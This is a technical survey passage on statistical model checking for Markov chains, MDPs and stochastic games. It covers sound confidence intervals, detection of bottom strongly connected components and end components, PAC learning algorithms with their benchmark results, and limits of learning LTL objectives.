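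Detecting BSCCs also takes more memory than ordinary SMC, which stores only the current state and the tally of results, however large the system is. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out that a program that detects BSCCs has to store the states it has visited, possibly all of them. Their tool, modes, instead assumes that every BSCC has a single state, so it can stop a run when it reaches a state it can never leave. They observe that most models in a large public benchmark collection satisfy this assumption when the question is the probability of reaching a goal. For these models the simpler rule needs neither p_min nor repeated visits, but it would never end a run in the 42-state BSCC of herman(21).

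Budde and colleagues mainly study the statistics that tools apply once the runs are finished. They surveyed the default methods that current SMC tools use to estimate a probability. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools use a method that guarantees the stated confidence. When the user fixes the precision instead, only two of ten do. A common fault is to keep sampling until the confidence interval looks narrow enough, which favours samples that happen to vary little. In tests of this procedure on 44 benchmark problems about expected rewards, the nominal 95% confidence intervals for one problem contained the true value only 72% of the time. The sequential test that Daca and colleagues use is sound by Budde and colleagues' standard, provided that the user accepts either answer inside the indifference region.

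Most of the sound tools use a bound that requires 18,445 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is also sound, calculates the error from the exact distribution of the number of successes and needs at most 9,701 runs.

Unlimited run length is also a problem for expected rewards, such as the average total cost before a system reaches its goal. Even if every run reaches the goal, a rare and very long run could add a lot to the average. Budde and colleagues prove that upper limits on the number of states and on the reward per state, together with p_min, are enough for a guarantee. But the required run length again contains the factor (1/p_min)^|S|, and for a chain with five states and p_min = 0.05 it exceeds 10⁸ blocks of five steps.

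For practical use, they therefore guarantee only a lower bound on the expected reward. The program sets the highest results to zero before it takes the average. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, these are about the highest 1.4% of all results. This share shrinks as the number of runs grows, so the bound approaches the true value. In their tests, ten times as many runs reduced its distance from the true value by a factor of 2.6 on average.

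## How does the idea carry over to systems with choices?

Daca and colleagues named Markov decision processes (MDPs) as future work. An MDP is a Markov chain with choices. In each state a strategy picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. The choices can represent a controller's decisions, such as which way a robot moves, or anything else the model leaves open, such as the order in which parallel processes act. In 2019, Křetínský, Pranav Ashok and Maximilian Weininger published an algorithm for MDPs that keeps the counting rule for BSCCs but uses it in a different procedure.

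### Many chains in one

In a Markov chain, "eventually r" has a single probability. In an MDP, the probability depends on the strategy, and the usual aim is to find the highest probability that any strategy achieves. Each strategy turns the MDP into a different Markov chain. For reaching a goal, it is enough to consider strategies that always pick the same action in the same state, but an MDP with 20 states and two actions in each already has over a million of these. Some SMC tools pick actions at random or test a sample of strategies. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) points out that these methods give only a lower bound on the best probability.

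Suppose that the only action in a state t leads to u, and that u has two actions. "Back" returns to t, while "try" leads to r with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. A strategy that always picks "back" keeps the run in {t, u} forever. The set {t, u}, together with the actions that stay inside it, is an end component, the counterpart of a BSCC in an MDP. A run can stay in an end component forever if the strategy picks suitable actions, and the component's states can all reach one another by those actions. Under any strategy, a run ends up in some end component with probability 1. But a run that circles between t and u is little evidence about whether r can be reached, because it circles only as long as the strategy picks "back". The highest probability of reaching r from t is 0.5.

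End components also disrupt the usual calculation, which starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the best probability from each state (for the goal, both are 1) and repeatedly recomputes them from the bounds of the next states. Here the upper bound of t equals the upper bound of u, which is the larger of the upper bounds of t and "try". The upper bounds of t and u both start at 1 and never fall, because each is recomputed from the other. The remedy is to identify the end component and lower the upper bounds of its states to the highest upper bound among the actions leading out of it, or to 0 if no action leads out and the goal is not inside.

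### A guarantee that takes too long

In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that the true value lies between the reported bounds with at least a chosen probability. The algorithm needs p_min and upper limits on the number of states and the number of actions per state. It adapts delayed Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that stores only a few numbers for each state-action pair.

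The algorithm updates its bounds without estimating transition probabilities. Each time it takes an action, it adds the next state's upper bound to a running total for that action, and after m times it computes the average. If the average is clearly below the action's current upper bound, the algorithm replaces that bound with the average plus a safety margin ε̄. It raises lower bounds in the same way.

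The delay m is roughly proportional to 1/ε̄², and ε̄ must be very small because errors can build up from state to state. Ashok and colleagues calculated m for several benchmarks, including "consensus", a model of a randomised agreement protocol with only 272 states. On this model, the algorithm needs about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update, which corresponds to an ε̄ of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. For comparison, the universe is about 10²⁶ nanoseconds old. The test for end components is as impractical as it is for chains.

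Brázdil and colleagues ran experiments only with a companion algorithm that has access to the full model. Their 2024 revision repairs the theory, because one lemma in the original was false. The lemma's proof applied a bound for independent random variables to dependent ones. They found a similar mistake in the paper that introduced delayed Q-learning.

### Learning a cautious model

Ashok and colleagues got rid of the long delay by having the program build a model of the MDP as it runs. The program works in rounds, each consisting of a batch of simulations and a calculation.

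During the simulations, the program counts how often each action leads to each next state. In the first round it picks actions at random, and in later rounds it picks those with the highest upper bound. A run ends when it reaches the goal or gets stuck in an end component.

The program then estimates the transition probabilities. If it has taken an action n times and arrived in a certain state k times, its estimate for that transition is

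k/n − c, where c = √(ln(1/δ_T) / (2n)),

or 0 if this is negative. Here δ_T is the permitted error for a single transition, and c comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. The estimate is deliberately low, and exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction δ_T of cases.

The estimates for one action therefore add up to less than 1. The lower bound counts the missing probability as failure, and the upper bound counts it as going straight to the goal. Suppose the program has taken "try" five times, reaching r once and the dead end four times. With δ_T = 0.1, c is 0.48, so the estimates are 0 for r and 0.32 for the dead end. Once the program has identified the dead end, the upper bound for "try" falls to 0.68. This bound is correct even though the sample was misleading. After 500 samples, c is below 0.05 and the interval is roughly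 0.45 to 0.55. On an example of this size, the 2014 algorithm would take more than a billion steps before attempting an update.

Next, in the part of the MDP it has explored, the program passes the bounds from each state to those that lead to it and lowers the upper bounds in end components. If the two bounds for the initial state are close enough, it stops. Otherwise it begins another round.

### What the counting rule becomes

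A set of states is a candidate if, judging by the transitions so far, a strategy could keep a run inside it. The program accepts the candidate as an end component once it has sampled every staying action, meaning every action that has not yet led out of the set, at least

ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min)

times. As for chains, k samples miss an undiscovered exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k.

For example, suppose an action in state v leads back to v, to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 1/3. If the first sample leads back to v, {v} looks like an end component. With p_min = 1/3 and δ_T = 0.1, the formula gives 5.7, so the program needs six samples. The bound on the chance of missing an exit in all six is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. The true chance is only about 0.14% because the action has two exits, but the bound has to cover the case of a single exit.

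Unlike in a BSCC, actions that lead out of the set don't count against it, since a strategy can avoid them.

The program also pools its counts over all runs. Daca and colleagues restart the count when a set becomes the candidate, because they allot a permitted error to each candidate. Ashok and colleagues allot it to transitions instead. The first n samples of an action miss a given exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n, regardless of which runs they come from or what the candidate was at the time, so the program can keep counts from earlier visits. Later runs can stop soon after they enter an end component that the program has already recognised.

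The algorithm gives round i a permitted error of δ/2^i, out of a total of δ, and divides it equally among all transitions the explored part could have. An action has at most 1/p_min possible next states, so each transition's share, δ_T, is the round's permitted error times p_min, divided by the number of explored state–action pairs. With δ = 0.1, p_min = 0.01 and 1,000 pairs, δ_T in the first round is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each staying action then needs 1,444 samples in total. Estimating one transition probability to within 0.01 takes many more, about 73,000.

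The result is an interval for the best probability, whereas the algorithm for chains gives a yes or no answer about whether the probability meets a threshold. The method also covers stochastic games, in which a second player tries to keep the run from the goal. Ashok and colleagues gave the first SMC algorithm with a PAC guarantee for these games. In a game, the program may lower the upper bounds only in end components that the opponent has no reason to leave. It must also be able to choose the opponent's actions during the simulations, or rely on the opponent to play fairly, because an opponent who avoided the best strategy in the simulations would leave no data about it.

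### Results and guarantees

Ashok and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 benchmarks (11 MDPs and five taken from stochastic games), with 30 minutes for each and 10,000 simulations per round. They treated each system both as a black box, with only p_min known, and as a grey box, with the number of next states for each action also known. The table gives the width of the final interval for some of the benchmarks.

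| Model | States | Black box | Grey box | Steps before first update in the 2014 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.009 | 10³³⁸ |
| pacman | 498 | 0.009 | 0.0006 | 10¹⁸⁰¹ |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 | 10⁵⁹⁹⁸ |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.867 | 0 | 10⁹⁹⁴⁷ |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 | 10¹¹⁰⁰⁹⁷ |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 | 10¹²⁹⁴³⁰ |

Six of the 16 systems ended with an interval narrower than 0.1 when treated as black boxes. The program gave no information on five others, and on four of those it did not finish the first batch of simulations. When the systems were treated as grey boxes, 15 of the 16 ended with an interval narrower than 0.01.

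As with chains, knowing the number of next states lets the program check for exits without any statistics, and it also tightens the bounds. Once the program has sampled all next states of an action, the missing probability must go to those states, so the program can use their bounds in place of 0 and 1. It found the exact value, 1, on eight grey-box benchmarks. These cases are favourable because whether some strategy reaches the goal with certainty depends only on which transitions exist, not on how likely they are. But on an additional grey-box Markov chain with 41 states and a true value of 0.7, the interval after 30 minutes was still 0.11 to 0.99.

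The user can stop the program at any time, and the interval then contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. But the interval may be as wide as [0, 1]. Ashok and colleagues prove that it shrinks to any chosen width only for a variant with a slightly larger c and large enough batches. Their proof bounds the accumulated error by an expression that contains (1/p_min)^(|S|·r), where r is a number of steps large enough that the best probability within r steps is close to the best probability with no step limit. The required number of simulations is therefore as unrealistic as the run lengths that earlier methods fixed in advance for chains. Ashok and colleagues say it is unclear whether the version they tested converges at all.

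### Getting more from each sample

In 2022, Chaitanya Agarwal, Křetínský and colleagues extended the approach to mean payoff, the long-run average reward, for MDPs in discrete and continuous time. Mean payoff depends on the probabilities inside an end component, as it does in a BSCC, whereas for reaching a goal the program can ignore them once it has recognised the component.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) keeps the overall procedure and improves its statistics. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of any bounded quantity, but for simple counts it gives wider intervals than necessary. If 1,000 samples of an action never lead to some state, the Hoeffding upper bound on that transition's probability is 3.9% at 90% confidence, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.3%. The gain is much smaller for probabilities near one half, and in the 2024 paper's worst-case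 comparison the better intervals required between a sixth and a third fewer samples.

The larger savings come from skipping estimates that the answer doesn't depend on. The program doesn't have to allot any of the permitted error to transitions inside end components, or to transitions from states whose value is already certain to be 0 or 1. An action with two possible next states needs only one estimate, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If a state can be entered in only one way, the program can treat the step into it and the step out of it as a single step.

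On nine benchmarks with known transition graphs, the combined improvements cut the number of samples needed to reach the same interval width by a factor of 2 to 134, with a factor above ten on six of them. The number fell from 5,520 to 754 on "consensus" and from 61,140 to 455 on a version of "zeroconf".

In a black box, the program must first establish which transitions exist. Meggendorfer and colleagues propose adding up the lower bounds on the probabilities of the next states seen so far. They print p_min as the threshold for this sum, but the argument only works with 1 − p_min, because the remaining probability is then too small for another transition. When an action has led to just one state, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound makes this condition the same as the counting rule. For p_min = 0.01 and a permitted error of 0.1, that takes 230 samples, compared with about 11,500 using Hoeffding's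 inequality.

### Temporal logic and the limits of learning

For LTL, the program can simulate the product of the MDP and a Rabin automaton, as it does for chains. A BSCC is accepting or not as a whole, but a strategy can keep a run within part of an end component. For a pair (E, F), it is therefore enough that the end component contains a smaller one with a state from F and none from E. Brázdil and colleagues used this in 2014 to reduce LTL to reaching such components. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) that the 2019 algorithm could in principle be extended similarly.

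Some prior knowledge is needed here too. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that if nothing is known about the transition probabilities, a PAC guarantee for the learned strategy is possible only for formulas that can be decided in a fixed number of steps, such as "a is true now and in the next step". They illustrate this with two MDPs in which a run starts in a state g with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the run stays in g. The two MDPs differ only in which action can lead to the goal and which to the trap.

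Until a run leaves g, a learner can only guess between the two. As with the unseen exit in a chain, whatever the number of steps, p can be too small for them to be enough, unless a known p_min rules this out.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no such guarantee exists for reaching a goal or for avoiding a failure. Their definition of a PAC guarantee lets the number of bad strategies a learner outputs grow arbitrarily fast with the size of the MDP and the required precision, so their result rules out even very slow learners.

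p_min is not the only knowledge that suffices. Perez and colleagues use a "recurrence time" T, within which a run almost certainly visits every state of some BSCC twice, whichever action a strategy fixes for each state. Given T and the number of states and actions, their algorithm treats every action it has not sampled often enough as if it led to success, which draws the simulations towards it. The number of samples grows only polynomially with T and the other parameters. But a user who knows only p_min and the number of states has to derive T from them, and the formula again contains p_min^|S|. For ten states, p_min = 0.01 and an error of 1%, T comes to about 10²² steps, twice the run length that Brázdil and colleagues would fix for a chain of that size.

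*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't need p_min but gives a weaker guarantee. The algorithm works in stages and assumes in stage k that p_min is at least 1/2^k. It uses the cautious estimates and the end-component rule of Ashok and colleagues, and halves the permitted error and the target precision at each stage. If the true p_min is 0.01, the assumption is false for the first six stages and true from the seventh on. Bounds from the early stages may be wrong, so the algorithm recalculates them at every stage.

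With enough simulations per stage, only finitely many stages fail. Only finitely many strategies fix one action per state, so once the precision is finer than the gap between the best and next-best values, a nearly optimal strategy must be optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore eventually outputs only optimal strategies. But the user cannot tell when this happens, because it depends on p_min and the gap.

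Palasamudram and colleagues tested a modified version of the algorithm on nine benchmarks and found that the learned strategy usually stopped improving at about the second stage. The bounds took much longer to converge. On a model of the dining philosophers problem, they began to converge only around stage 16, so for most of the run the strategy was already optimal but could not be confirmed as such.
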